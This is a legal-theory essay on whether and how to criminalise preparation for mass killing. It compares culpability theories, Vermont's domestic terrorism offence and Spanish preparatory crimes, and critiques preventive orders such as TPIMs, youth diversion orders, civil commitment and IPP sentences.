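The hardest problem in drafting an offence of preparing mass killing is what to put in place of section 5's requirement of a cause. That requirement excludes ordinary murder plots. It also helps with evidence, since people with a cause usually say so, read about it and talk to others who share it. Lord Anderson, a former reviewer of terrorism legislation, argues for looking beyond the cause. In a remark quoted by the Prime Minister's Office, he says that crimes outside the definition of terrorism can have many of its hallmarks, including grievances that grow online, victims chosen at random and a wish for notoriety. He is right about the harm, but a lonely boy's fantasies about a massacre are harder to interpret than Renshaw's speech in the pub, because the boy may have no associates and no goal.

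There may be many such boys. In the year to March 2025, Prevent received 469 referrals for a fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks where no other ideology was involved. The quarterly number rose from 82 at the end of 2024 to 279 at the start of 2025. Rudakubana pleaded guilty that January, so some of the rise probably reflects more reporting by worried teachers rather than a change in teenagers' behaviour. A handful of these people may have been planning attacks, but most surely were not, and some will have written things that would look terrible in court. Parliament has created youth diversion orders as an alternative to prosecution for young suspects who have become involved with terrorist material, and it would be odd to have nothing comparable for those suspected of preparing a mass killing.

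In *Criminalising Pre-Inchoate Terrorism-Related Offences*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on British terrorism offences that apply long before any attack, Lee argues that the earlier liability begins, the harder it becomes to explain it as punishment for something wrong the person has done. Her main concern is with offences such as viewing a document once. This objection has less force against an offence of planning a massacre if the offence requires a settled intention to kill, but that advantage shrinks if a court can find the intention in a few violent messages and a bus timetable.

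Vermont has already tried to solve the same problem. In February 2018 police there arrested Jack Sawyer, an 18-year-old who had bought a shotgun, kept a journal about attacking his former school and sent messages about it to a friend, who reported him. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, but had to drop those charges after the state's Supreme Court found that the evidence showed only preparation. Within weeks the legislature created an offence of domestic terrorism, though too late to apply it to Sawyer. The offence requires no political motive. It covers a person who takes a "substantial step" towards a crime, intending to kill or seriously injure several people, and the maximum sentence is 20 years.

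The Vermont offence begins later than section 5 because the step must strongly corroborate the intention. A journal would probably be enough only if the person also had something like a shotgun. The Vermont offence would be a sensible model for Britain, with two additions: the Director of Public Prosecutions should have to consent to each case, as is already required for section 5, and there should be a German-style rule for people who give up their plans. Police would object that they might have to wait until a boy had bought a weapon. They could still search his home and warn the school in the meantime, and a written plan would remain evidence if he went further.

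Parliament will also have to decide how many intended victims make an attack a mass-casualty one. Davies-Jones spoke of people "intending to kill multiple people", which on its ordinary meaning could include a man who plans to kill his wife and her lover. If the minimum were higher, prosecutors would have to prove how many deaths a vague plan involved. Wherever Parliament sets the minimum, the offence would cover the office worker if he means to poison the coffee urn but not if he means to poison one cup. The number of lives at risk is a reason to intervene earlier in the first case, but the intended victim in the second might reasonably ask why preparing to kill her should stay lawful for longer.

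## Arguments for and against punishing people before harm

Many theorists think that whether the office worker deserves punishment depends on his choices and not on whether he hurts his colleague. Some of them would punish him as soon as he acts on his plan, but the strictest think he deserves no punishment until he puts the poison beyond his control. Others accept early offences under conditions that they have tried to write down.

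### Luck and the failed attempt

Suppose two office workers each tip the same toxin into a colleague's coffee. One colleague drinks it and dies. The other goes off to answer her phone, and a cleaner pours the coffee away. In England the first man must receive a life sentence, while the second will probably receive a lighter one. Supporters of the *culpability view* think this is unfair, for the following reasons:

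1. People deserve punishment for what they choose to do, given what they intend and believe.
2. Both men made the same choice with the same intention.
3. Only a phone call, which neither man controlled, made the outcomes different.
4. The two men therefore deserve the same punishment.

In *Equal Punishment for Failed Attempts* (1995), the philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed would-be assassins who had identical intentions but got different results for reasons beyond their control. He reported that some American states commonly released people convicted of attempted murder after a few months, which is hard to defend if they had done everything they could to kill. Richard Lippke, a professor of criminal justice, counts Ashworth among the other supporters of equal punishment.

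Opponents, including Duff, reply that what a person has done includes the result, so the man whose colleague died must answer for a death. Most of Robinson and Darley's respondents would probably agree, since they gave the heaviest sentences for completed crimes. Opponents can add that luck also decides whether a man ever works beside somebody he hates, and a court that tried to correct for that would end up punishing people for crimes they would have committed in another job. A supporter can answer that the second poisoner, unlike those people, did try to kill. That seems right about blame, but a court may still give the killer a longer sentence to mark the loss of a life.

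On the timeline, the argument applies only to the seventh stage, when both men have finished acting. A man who has poisoned a cup and walked away can only wait, so whether the phone rings is luck. The argument doesn't extend to a man arrested while still buying his materials, even if the police arrived by luck, because he still had to decide whether to go on. That decision was up to him, so it isn't luck in the same sense.

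### Alexander and Ferzan on unleashed risk

The American legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan agree that results should not affect punishment, but they reach a very different conclusion about preparation. According to *When Are Inchoate Crimes Culpable and Why?* (2009), a chapter of their book *Crime and Culpability*, a person first acts culpably when he "unleashes a risk of harm that he believes he can no longer control". They mean control "through exercise of reason and will alone", so a man who could still stop by deciding to has not yet acted culpably.

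One argument against punishing preparation starts from the premise that people deserve punishment for knowingly imposing unjustified risks on others. Someone who can still call off his plan has not yet imposed the risk he has in mind. If the state punishes him anyway, it is punishing him for what it predicts he will do.

Alexander and Ferzan (2012), in *Risk and Inchoate Crimes*, give several reasons to doubt the reply that forming the plan was already a wrong. The office worker may change his mind. His intention is also conditional, since he would presumably drop the plan if his colleague resigned or a guard began searching bags. When the time comes, the circumstances might make the act more or less blameworthy than he now expects. If a man decides on Monday to kill, relents on Tuesday and decides again on Wednesday, it is unclear whether he is worse than someone who decided once. It is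 also unclear whether a plan held for a year is worse than one held for an hour.

The point about conditional intentions is the weakest. *Mens Rea and Inchoate Crimes*, a law journal article, points out that most American states allow a person to renounce an attempt, and that nobody could renounce an unconditional purpose. Lawmakers have evidently accepted that a conditional intention can be criminal. Almost everything anyone intends is conditional, including the plans of people who go on to commit murder.

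Under this theory the office worker deserves no punishment for the planned murder while he buys the materials, makes the toxin or carries it to work. He becomes guilty when he leaves the poisoned cup where his colleague may drink from it before he can stop her, and he is equally guilty whether or not she drinks. Geddes, with his knife and rope in the school lavatories, would not be guilty of an attempt. The office worker might be guilty of something smaller earlier if he knows that making the toxin could poison his neighbours, because he has then already imposed that risk on them.

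Simons's review, *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, asked what criminal law would be like "if we took retributivist principles very seriously" and called the book's answers controversial. A later book by the same authors, *Reflections on Crime and Culpability*, maintained both the claim about results and the claim about preparation.

Opponents of punishing people before harm still want the police to intervene. Ferzan (2013), in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, compares the planner with an attacker in a case of self-defence. Someone who intends a crime and has begun to act on his intention has no standing to complain if others assume he will go through with it and stop him. Punishing him requires the further claim that he already deserves to suffer for it. Alexander and Ferzan, in *Danger*, argue that dangerous people can become liable to "preventive restrictions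 of liberty" instead, so that legislatures need not stretch the criminal law. The textbook chapter *Punishing Attempts* notes that the police would have less authority to step in early without inchoate offences. A legislature could, however, give them that authority directly.

Many people feel that we must wait until an attack is under way even to stop the attacker. Katz (2022), in *Preempting Oneself*, finds this intuition odd when we know the attack is coming. People may have the intuition partly because in real life we rarely know that an attack is coming.

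In *Attempts and Renunciations*, Lippke objects to Alexander and Ferzan's theory with the example of a sniper who buys a rifle, learns to shoot, hides outside his rival's house before dawn and waits for him to come out. If the police arrest him there, Alexander and Ferzan would not let a court convict him of an attempt. Yet some people in his position would have fired if nothing had stopped them, and Lippke thinks they seem to deserve the same punishment as those who did fire. The theory was meant to remove luck from punishment, but it makes the sniper's guilt depend on whether the police arrive before he pulls the trigger. Alexander and Ferzan can reply that until he fires, he has not made the choice that matters. This reply is consistent, but it means the court need not consider why he was hiding there.

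### Duff's reply

Alexander and Ferzan quote Duff in support of their theory. He wrote that the state should be "slow to coerce" people on the ground that they are likely to do wrong, since that treats them as if they will not listen to the reasons against it. But Duff thinks that some preparation deserves punishment. His *Risks, Culpability and Criminal Liability* (2012) begins by describing the *enterprises* that fill our lives, such as giving a dinner party, which includes planning the menu and shopping. On this view, a man buying poison has already started on a murder in the way that a man buying vegetables has started on dinner. The comparison does not settle much, however, since either man can still abandon his plan, and the man buying poison has not yet harmed anyone.

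Duff has a stronger argument, which Ferzan quotes in a footnote. He writes that an intended murder weapon, a forged financial statement or information on bomb-making is "dangerous in ways I cannot completely control", and that bad reasons for having such things cannot justify the danger. A chef's knives might also hurt somebody by accident or after a theft, but the chef has a good reason to own them. The office worker keeps a toxin only because he means to kill with it. He therefore has no right to impose the small risk that a visitor will find the jar, and he is already imposing it at the fifth stage.

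Duff's argument answers the claim that the office worker has done nothing yet. But Alexander and Ferzan could accept almost all of it, because they too would punish him for a risk that he knows he can't fully control. That risk, however, is of an accident, and it is much smaller than the risk he plans to create. Duff's argument would justify convicting him of keeping a deadly substance without excuse. By itself it can't justify a sentence that reflects the planned murder, and it has little force against a plotter whose only preparations are a bus timetable and a pair of boots.

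Duff also opposes punishing people merely for being dangerous. In *Criminalizing Endangerment* (2005), he wrote that someone with a violent character endangers others only when he begins to act on it.

### Answering for a later choice

A *remote harm* is one that would follow only if the accused or someone else made a further choice. In a 1996 essay, the penal theorist Andreas von Hirsch argued that the state must be able to show why the accused can fairly be held responsible for the eventual harm, a requirement he called *fair imputation*. He and Simester developed the idea in *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), the book Ferzan reviewed in 2013.

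Legislators usually decide whether to ban something by weighing the seriousness and likelihood of the harm against the value of the conduct and the loss of liberty, then checking that the ban would not infringe rights such as free expression. Simester and von Hirsch object that this method treats liberty as one more factor without saying how much it should count. Conviction also condemns a person, and they think people have a moral right not to be falsely condemned. If the harm depends on somebody else's free choice, the state has to explain what the accused did wrong.

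They answer that he must be *normatively involved* in the other person's choice, for example by urging the crime, advising on it or helping with it. A friend who tells the office worker how much poison to use is involved in this way, but a novelist whose plot gives the worker the idea is not, even if she could have foreseen that some reader would copy it.

To judge suppliers, they look at the product's *core function*. Military flamethrowers, unlike cars, have no legitimate use, so someone who sells them is involved in what his customers do with them. In borderline cases they would require proof that the accused intended the product to be used for a crime. A shopkeeper who sells rat poison would therefore not be punished unless he wanted it used on a person.

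Ferzan thinks this lets too many people off. She borrows an example from the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who says no one is entitled to send a jogger across Central Park at night to buy cigarettes. If the jogger were attacked, the attacker would be to blame, but so would the person who sent the jogger for such a poor reason. Ferzan would ask whether the risk was justified, even if the harm depended on someone else's choice. Her question seems better for judging a person, but it is harder to turn into a statute, as she concedes when she says she has relocated the problem without solving it. Section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 lies in between, since a shopkeeper is guilty if he believes his customer will commit the crime.

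Simester and von Hirsch have a different objection when the later choice to commit the crime would be the accused's own. If the state bans harmless conduct merely because it may tempt a person into crime, it treats her as a child who can't control herself. They accept that trying to hurt someone is wrong even at an early stage, so they can allow an offence of possessing burglar's tools with intent to burgle, but not a ban on crowbars for everyone.

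Ferzan doubts that this distinction holds. A man with a crowbar and a plan can still decide to stay at home, so convicting him also seems to treat him as unable to stop. But convicting him differs from a general ban, because it relies on a choice he has made rather than a guess about choices people might make. The victim's view also matters. If the office worker's colleague discovered the jar and the plan, she would reasonably think that he had already wronged her. Many people would agree that he deserves some punishment for that, though it's much harder to say how much.

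### Husak's conditions

The philosopher Douglas Husak has tried to limit criminal law more generally. In *Overcriminalization* (2008) he argues that the state should punish people only for wrongful conduct, in proportion to what they deserve, and only to prevent a harm or evil that is more than trivial. Many offences cause no harm in themselves and exist to reduce the chance of a later one. For these he adds four conditions:

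- The conduct must create a substantial risk of the later harm.
- Banning the conduct must actually reduce that risk.
- The state must be entitled to punish someone who caused the harm directly and on purpose.
- The accused must be culpable to some degree for the risk of that later harm.

Simester and von Hirsch also accept the condition about direct harm and use it to reject the claim that the state may ban drugs because they make people lazy. Laziness isn't a crime, so a legislature can't punish people for doing something that might lead to it.

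A law against having ordinary rat poison would fail Husak's test, because hardly any buyer is a murderer and most have no bad purpose. A law against making a deadly toxin in order to kill would pass easily. A law against buying household materials for a murder falls in between. The purpose makes the buyer culpable, but the risk is substantial only if enough such buyers go through with it, and nobody knows how many do.

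Clear rules nearly always cover some people who are no danger to anyone. Husak accepts this when there is no practical alternative. A ban on crossing the centre line on a bend applies even to a driver who knows that the road ahead is empty, because a court can't reliably tell him from a driver who was merely lucky. Ferzan answers that this may justify making the rule but not punishing someone the court knows was safe. In her view, a driver who runs a red light at noon with nobody in sight does no wrong, but one doing 100 miles an hour among other cars undermines the speed limit for everyone, however skilful he is.

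A careful scientist who keeps a pathogen without registering it is more like the fast driver. The inspections work only if officials know who holds which pathogens, so she weakens a protection that other people rely on. On Ferzan's reasoning, though, her punishment should fit that wrong, not the epidemic the system exists to prevent.

### Spain's widening law

Spanish law punishes preparation more widely than the general part of its criminal code suggests. The general part covers only conspiracy, incitement and public provocation, and only for a limited list of crimes. *Is Prevention Better than Cure?* (Alonso Rimo, 2021) shows that the chapters on particular offences contain many more preparatory crimes. Legislators added many of them in 2010 and 2015.

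One of these offences carries up to five years in prison for having a book in order to indoctrinate oneself to commit a terrorist offence, even if the person never opened it. Alonso Rimo calls this "preparation cubed" because the terrorist offence can itself be preparatory, such as recruiting others. Two people who agreed to buy the book could also be guilty, and Spain's Supreme Court has referred to the risk of a "continuous loop" of liability. A person can also face nearly eight years for having a container designed to hide counterfeit money that he has not yet acquired.

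Alonso Rimo argues that a liberal state may punish harmful acts but not dangerous people. If it punishes preparation as heavily as the completed crime, the act of preparing can't explain the sentence, so the state must be punishing the person for being dangerous. He calls this "pre-punishment", after the science fiction writer Philip K. Dick. His inference is fair when a judge imposes equal sentences. A shared maximum sentence is weaker evidence, because judges can still distinguish between cases, as the Court of Appeal told them to do for section 5.

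He would limit preparatory offences to preparations for killing and, at most, for serious attacks on health. The conduct must actually increase the danger, even if the legislature presumes that it does, and preparing to prepare should not be a crime. Sentences should be considerably lower than those for attempts or completed crimes. The office worker who makes a toxin could still be guilty, but not the one who only reads about poisons.

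These limits would remove the worst Spanish offences, but the list of target crimes seems too short. It leaves out kidnapping, so it wouldn't cover Geddes, and it leaves out rape unless the victim's health is at stake. Registration offences for pathogens would also be hard to justify under these limits, because they apply to careful owners who have not increased the danger much.

### Room to turn back

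A person arrested while buying materials for a crime can say that he might have stopped. Ashworth, quoted by Ferzan, worries that convicting people for any act done with a criminal intention would deny them the chance to change their minds, "whether through repentance or failure of courage". Walen answers that a person who has formed an intention has committed himself. This argument also has some force, because respecting someone as a responsible adult partly means holding him to what he has decided.

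The philosopher Yaffe (2011) writes that punishing in advance "seems no better than punishing for something the person did not do". That would be a decisive objection to sentencing the office worker for the murder he had not committed, but it doesn't apply to a smaller sentence for making a toxin in order to kill, which he did.

Heavy sentences for early steps also have a practical drawback, Alonso Rimo points out, because they can remove a reason to stop. Suppose a court would give a man twelve years for preparing a murder and fifteen for attempting it. Once he has prepared, going on adds only three years. If preparation carried two years, going on would add thirteen. Few plotters know the sentencing guidelines, but a man who believes his life is already ruined has little to lose by going on.

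The usual remedy is to let people off if they abandon the crime voluntarily, as the Model Penal Code and German law do for attempts. Shachar, in *Wresting Control from Luck*, argues that legislators who removed luck from the law by punishing attempts more severely could have balanced this by fully exonerating anyone who stopped. He thinks Israel and the United States missed this opportunity because of an unwarranted concern with whether people had stopped for morally good reasons.

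Lippke similarly proposes a "buffer zone" around serious crimes. A person who enters it has come close enough for a court to call him to account, but he can escape punishment by showing that he turned back through his own reason and will, even if his motive was not especially moral. This would let a court question the sniper while preserving most of the freedom to change one's mind that Alexander and Ferzan want to protect.

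It doesn't help everyone, because someone the police interrupt can rarely prove that he was about to give up. Lippke accepts that a few such people will be punished without deserving it, but he thinks they can't complain much if the law gave them fair warning not to come so close to harming others. This answer is reasonable for a man lying in the weeds with a rifle but less reasonable for someone who has only bought castor beans, so it gets weaker the earlier an offence begins.

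Ferzan (2011) argues in *Inchoate Crimes at the Prevention/Punishment Divide* that prevention could deal with changes of mind better than punishment does. The authorities could end restrictions on a person once he had given up his plan, while a prison sentence for what he did would continue. This advantage depends on officials believing that he has given up the plan, and they would have good reason to be cautious.

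### When the harm would be vast and irreversible

Early offences are easiest to defend when the plan is to start an epidemic. Punishment afterwards can't help the people who died, and the threat of it may not deter an attacker who expects to die. Releasing a pathogen in a crowded station could take seconds, so the police may not get a chance to step in at the last moment, as they did when Campbell was a yard from the post office. Waiting to see whether the attacker changes his mind would put thousands of other people's lives at risk. Strict rules on pathogens also place no burden on most people. On this argument, the state should act as soon as it has evidence of such a plan.

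Several of these authors allow for this. Simester and von Hirsch include the seriousness of the harm in the weighing they describe, and Lippke suggests that his buffer zone might be wider for graver crimes. Ferzan, in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence*, agrees that the state has an interest in intervening as early as possible, since protecting citizens is one of its most important roles. Hulme calls that responsibility the core justification for preventive action against serious harms.

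The argument is convincing as a case for stopping people. The police may watch the man, seize his cultures and arrest him, and Alexander and Ferzan would not object in principle to restraining him. The argument also supports licences, inspections and checks on customers.

As a case for punishment, this argument has a narrower scope. Someone who intends to start an epidemic, and has begun work on it, has done something worse than the office worker, so a longer sentence can be just. But the size of the feared disaster doesn't show that a particular person intended it, or make reading about viruses wrong. Frightened jurors may be more willing to believe that a defendant intended the disaster, which is a reason to take more care with the evidence.

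Multiplying the harm by its probability also sets no natural limit on whom the state may punish. Suppose one in 10,000 buyers of an ordinary piece of laboratory equipment would use it to kill a million people. That averages 100 deaths per buyer, so the calculation would justify imprisoning all 10,000, although 9,999 of them would have hurt nobody. A legislature that wants to avoid this needs a principle that doesn't depend on the calculation. According to Lippke, Duff regards respect for people's capacity to choose rightly as a "categorical requirement", which the state may not weigh against preventing harm.

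Being that strict about everything is hard when a million lives are at risk. The most defensible position may be to let the size of the danger justify delays, searches and seizures that affect many people, but to convict only those who have done something wrong themselves.

### Conditions for a just preparatory offence

Alexander and Ferzan would prevent most preparation without punishing it. The other authors broadly agree on several conditions for punishment, though not all of them mention every one. The harm must be serious and one that the state could punish directly. The conduct must add to the danger. The accused must be connected to the harm by his own fault, usually because he intended it. The law should also tell people in advance what they may not do, because, as Simester and von Hirsch argue, a conviction should not come as a surprise. The sentence should be clearly lower than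 for the completed crime, and a person should have a reason to stop before causing the harm.

Lee examines a longer list of constraints on terrorism-related offences, including human rights and a requirement to choose the least restrictive alternative. That requirement matters most when the police could seize an item or watch a suspect instead of charging him.

The table applies the shorter list to the American offence of having a biological agent without a peaceful justification, 18 U.S.C. 175(b), and to the British offence of preparing terrorism in section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006.

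| Condition | 18 U.S.C. 175(b) | Section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Mostly met, though the definition of an agent also covers organisms that only spoil food | Mostly met, though terrorism includes serious damage to property |
| Conduct adds to the danger | Usually met, because of the type or quantity of the agent | Not required; any preparation is enough |
| Personal fault | Partly met; he must know what he has but need not intend harm | Met; he must intend terrorism or intend to help with it |
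| Clear warning | Doubtful for amateurs, who must guess what a court will find reasonable | Weak about conduct, but he knows his own intention |
| Lower sentence | Met; ten years, against life for possession as a weapon | Not met by the maximum, which is life, though judges grade the sentences |
| Reason to turn back | No defence for giving up the agent | No defence for giving up the plan |

Both offences need a defence like the German one, and section 5 also needs a lower maximum sentence for people who have done nothing more dangerous than buy a map.

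## Preventive orders, detention and the critique of the preventive state

A legislature that is reluctant to punish early preparation can restrict dangerous people instead. A judge might order the office worker to stay away from his colleague and keep no chemicals at home, without convicting him of a crime. Alexander and Ferzan prefer this to punishment, but a restriction is fair only if the state has good evidence of the danger and lifts the restriction when the danger has passed. British and American governments have a mixed record on both points.

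### A civil order backed by a criminal penalty

Simester and von Hirsch call the most common design for a preventive order a *two-step prohibition*. First, a court or minister orders a particular person to do or avoid certain things. The proceedings are civil, so the authority seeking the order usually has to show only that its claims about him are more likely true than not. Second, he commits a crime if he breaks the order. The prosecution must prove the breach beyond reasonable doubt, but does not have to prove the conduct that led to the order.

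The best-known example is the anti-social behaviour order, or ASBO, which Parliament introduced in 1998. Magistrates could make one against anyone aged ten or over whose behaviour was likely to cause harassment, alarm or distress. An order lasted at least two years, and breaching it carried up to five years in prison. In 2005, after a woman in Bath had repeatedly tried to drown herself, a court banned her from jumping into rivers. Some people went to prison for begging in breach of an order, although begging itself had not carried a prison sentence since the 1980s.

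In *R (McCann) v Manchester Crown Court* (2002), the House of Lords held that proceedings for an anti-social behaviour order (ASBO) were civil, so magistrates could rely on hearsay, but that they had to be sure the person had behaved as alleged because the consequences were so serious. By the end of 2013 courts had made more than 24,000 ASBOs, and people had breached 58 per cent of them at least once. A supporter could take the breach rate as proof that the courts had picked the right people, but it could equally mean that the conditions were hard to keep, such as a ban on a teenager entering the street where his friends lived.

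Edwards judges counter-terrorism law by four ideals: it should apply to everyone, and people should be able to know it, follow it and see it justified. By these standards, a preventive order has one advantage over a vague offence, because the person receives the rules in writing. But those rules apply only to that person, so walking down a street can be a crime for them and not for their neighbour.

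In 2014 Parliament replaced ASBOs, partly with an injunction whose breach is contempt of court and not a separate offence. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 returns to the older design with "respect orders" against anti-social behaviour, whose breach is a crime. According to a government memorandum published by the UK Parliament, the police, councils and social housing providers can seek these orders, which can also address causes of the behaviour such as alcohol or drug dependency. The Act's schedule on *CCE prevention orders on conviction* concerns people who exploit children for crime. A court sentencing an adult for any offence may impose such an order if, among other conditions, it finds on the balance of probabilities that they have exploited a child in this way, even if they were never tried for it.

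### Terrorism prevention and investigation measures

After the September 2001 attacks, Parliament let the Home Secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects whom the government could neither prosecute nor deport. The House of Lords ruled in 2004 that this was incompatible with human rights. Parliament replaced detention with control orders in 2005, and control orders with terrorism prevention and investigation measures (TPIMs) in 2011.

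The Home Secretary may impose a TPIM if she reasonably believes that someone is or has been involved in terrorism-related activity, and reasonably considers the measures necessary to protect the public. From 2015 until Parliament lowered the standard in 2021, she had to be satisfied of the involvement on the balance of probabilities. According to the government's factsheet on counter-terrorism in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a High Court judge gives permission unless her decision is "obviously flawed", and the police then serve the notice.

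The notice can require the person to live in another part of the country, wear an electronic tag and report to the police. It can also limit who they meet and how they use money, phones and computers. Breach carries up to five years in prison. A notice lasts a year, and the Home Secretary can extend it to a maximum of five years.

The judge can give permission without hearing from the suspect. A fuller review follows, but the suspect may not see all the evidence against him. A *special advocate*, a lawyer appointed to represent his interests, sees the secret material but generally cannot discuss it with him afterwards. In *AF* (2009), a control order case, the House of Lords held that a suspect must at least know enough about the allegations to answer them. It had held in *JJ* (2007) that an 18-hour daily curfew deprived people of their liberty, and that the Home Secretary had no power to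 do this by an ordinary control order.

According to the factsheet, 31 people received TPIM notices between December 2011 and the end of 2022, fewer than three a year. That is the best evidence that a severe preventive power can remain exceptional. But restrictions hold people less securely than prison does. Two early recipients absconded, one after entering a London mosque and leaving in a burqa.

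Since June 2026 the Home Secretary has also been able to forbid a person under a TPIM to possess anything that she reasonably considers could injure somebody, including a kitchen knife or a car. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation had recommended a power over knives and other blades only. The wider power can make it an offence for one person to possess objects that almost every household has. This is easier to justify than a general ban on such things, but the suspect may have to ask a minister for permission to have a kitchen knife.

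### Youth diversion orders

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* applies the two-step design to children. Under section 215 the police can ask a court for a *youth diversion order* against someone aged 10 to 21, or 12 to 21 in Scotland. The court must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the young person has done at least one of three things:

- committed a terrorism offence
- committed another fairly serious offence with a terrorist connection
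- engaged in conduct "likely to facilitate" a terrorism offence by anyone

It must also consider that the order is necessary to protect the public from terrorism or other serious harm, including serious violence and danger to life.

The third kind of conduct is very wide. The section doesn't require the young person to have intended or foreseen anything, and the terrorism offence may itself be committed well before any attack, such as possessing a manual. A twelve-year-old boy who sends a friend a link to a forum without understanding what the forum is for might qualify. His protection would then depend mostly on the court's judgement of what is necessary.

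The order can restrict whom he contacts, where he goes and how he uses his devices. It can impose a curfew, require him to attend appointments or answer questions, and let the police inspect his online accounts. In England and Wales it can include an electronic tag. Each condition must be necessary and should, as far as practicable, avoid interfering with school, work or religion. The order lasts up to 12 months, and a court can extend it twice, by six months each time.

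Under section 227 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person who breaks the order without a reasonable excuse commits an offence with a maximum sentence of two years. A 15-year-old whose order forbids a messaging app therefore commits a crime if he uses it to send his grandmother a birthday message, unless he has a reasonable excuse. It is also an offence for a person to knowingly give the police false information when the order requires him to provide information. The court can't respond to a breach with a conditional discharge, which would spare the offender punishment if he committed no further offence.

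| Order | Who decides | What the decision-maker must find about the past | Maximum length | Maximum sentence for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASBO (1998 to 2014) | Court | Anti-social behaviour, to the criminal standard after *McCann* | None | 5 years |
| TPIM | Home Secretary, with a judge's permission | Reasonable belief in involvement in terrorism-related activity | 5 years | 5 years |
| Youth diversion order | Court | A relevant offence or conduct likely to facilitate one, on the balance of probabilities | 2 years, with extensions | 2 years |

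The government argues that these orders can spare young people worse outcomes, such as terrorism charges. The factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes two boys, aged 17 and 15, whom police arrested over racist graffiti. Police found evidence of extreme views on their devices, and the older boy, who had broken terrorism laws, received 19 months in youth custody. The police think an order could have been an alternative to charges and reduced the risk of further radicalisation. Ministers add that prosecution for breaching an order should be a last resort, and that the orders can work where voluntary help from Prevent is not enough.

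For the 17-year-old, the order would probably have been kinder. But for someone prosecutors could never have convicted, an order adds restrictions and the risk of a criminal record that he would not otherwise have faced. The Act does not limit the orders to people who would have faced a charge, and an order does not prevent a later prosecution.

The arrest figures are also less alarming than the government's summary. Under-18s made up 20 per cent of terrorism arrests in the year to September 2023, up from 4 per cent four years earlier. A year later their share fell to 13 per cent because many more adults were arrested, while the number of children hardly changed, from about 35 to 32. But young people made up 20 per cent of the Security Service's cases by October 2025, so the worry about them has some basis.

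In March 2026 Baroness Doocey, a Liberal Democrat, proposed requiring the police to show the court which alternatives they had tried or rejected and whom they had consulted. She also wanted annual figures on breaches and on who received the orders. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), she argued that the missed warnings before the Southport murders showed the need to collect everything known about a child. She warned that officials can misread the intense interests of autistic children, who make up a very high share of counter-terrorism referrals.

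Lord Hanson, for the government, replied that the necessity test, official guidance and scrutiny by the Independent Reviewer would be enough. The Act as passed does not contain her proposals. It requires the police to consult the local youth offending team about an under-18 in England and Wales, but not the child's school or doctor.

In June 2026 an MP or peer asked whether youth diversion orders would resemble TPIMs. The minister Dan Jarvis called them a "risk management tool" but did not make the comparison (Parallel Parliament, *Youth Diversion Orders*, 2026). Under the Act, youth diversion orders can include curfews, tags, device inspection and a ban on possible weapons, as TPIMs can, though a youth order is shorter and a court makes it. The power to make the orders was not yet in force, and Jarvis promised to bring it into force as soon as possible.

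### Detention for predicted danger

Anthony Salerno, the reputed boss of New York's Genovese crime family, was charged with racketeering. Prosecutors asked a judge to keep him in jail until trial because they considered him a danger to others, not because he might flee. Under the Bail Reform Act of 1984, federal judges may detain people charged with certain serious crimes if clear and convincing evidence shows that no conditions of release would reasonably protect other people.

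In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the Bail Reform Act of 1984 by six votes to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that Congress intended pretrial detention to solve a pressing social problem, not to punish, and that the Act gave the accused a hearing, a lawyer and the right to question witnesses. He called detention without trial a "carefully limited exception" to the norm of liberty.

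Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, imagined a defendant whom a judge had detained as dangerous and a jury then acquitted. The government would have to release him, however dangerous he still seemed. His detention must therefore have depended partly on the charge, although a charge proves nothing about guilt.

Detention before trial is no longer much of an exception in federal courts. By the late 2010s judges were detaining about three-quarters of defendants, compared with fewer than a third in the mid-1980s. The figure includes immigration cases and people whom judges thought likely to flee, so not all of these detentions were based on predictions of danger.

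A defendant like Salerno is detained only until trial, but Leroy Hendricks had already served his sentence. He had a long history of sexually abusing children, and after about ten years in prison he was due to move to a halfway house. Kansas had just passed a law allowing indefinite confinement of people likely to commit sexual violence because of a "mental abnormality" or personality disorder. Hendricks told the jury that he could not control the urge to abuse children when he was under stress, and that only his death would guarantee that he never did so again. The jury found beyond reasonable doubt that he met the law's test for confinement.

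The Supreme Court upheld his confinement in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997) by five votes to four. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that it was civil and not a second punishment for the same crime. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, argued that the confinement looked like more punishment because Kansas had offered Hendricks no treatment until his prison sentence was over. In 2002 the Court added that the state must prove that the person has serious difficulty controlling their behaviour.

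About 20 states now have similar laws. Minnesota had confined more than 700 people under its law by 2015, when a federal judge found that the state had not fully discharged any of them in over 20 years. He ruled the programme unconstitutional, but an appeal court reversed him in 2017. The case for confining someone as candid as Hendricks is strong, but a programme that almost nobody leaves is hard to reconcile with the claim that it confines people only while they are dangerous.

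### The sentence England abolished

England built prediction into sentencing with *imprisonment for public protection*, or IPP. From April 2005, courts could impose it on people convicted of certain violent or sexual offences whom they judged dangerous. The judge set a minimum term to reflect the crime, after which the prisoner stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that the public no longer needed protection from him. At first, a court had to assume that someone with an earlier conviction for such an offence was dangerous, unless that would be unreasonable.

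Officials had expected about 900 extra prisoners, but courts imposed the sentence on 8,711 people. Some had minimum terms of under two years, and a few had minimum terms of only weeks. The Parole Board usually wanted evidence that a prisoner had reduced his risk, often by completing a course, but many prisons had no places on the courses. In *James, Wells and Lee v United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that detaining three men past their minimum terms without access to such courses was arbitrary.

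Parliament abolished the sentence for new cases in December 2012 but left existing prisoners under it. At the end of June 2025 about 2,400 people were still in prison on an IPP. Nearly 950 of them had never been released, and the rest had been recalled to prison from supervision in the community. The House of Commons Justice Committee proposed in 2022 that courts should resentence everyone affected. Governments of both main parties have refused, arguing that this would free people whom the Parole Board considers unsafe.

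The refusal shows how hard it is to correct a prediction once the state has acted on it. A prisoner may become angry, depressed or uncooperative because he has no release date, and the Board may then read his behaviour as a sign of danger. A minister will also be blamed if a freed prisoner kills, but hardly anyone notices when a harmless one stays in prison.

### How many innocent people a test would flag

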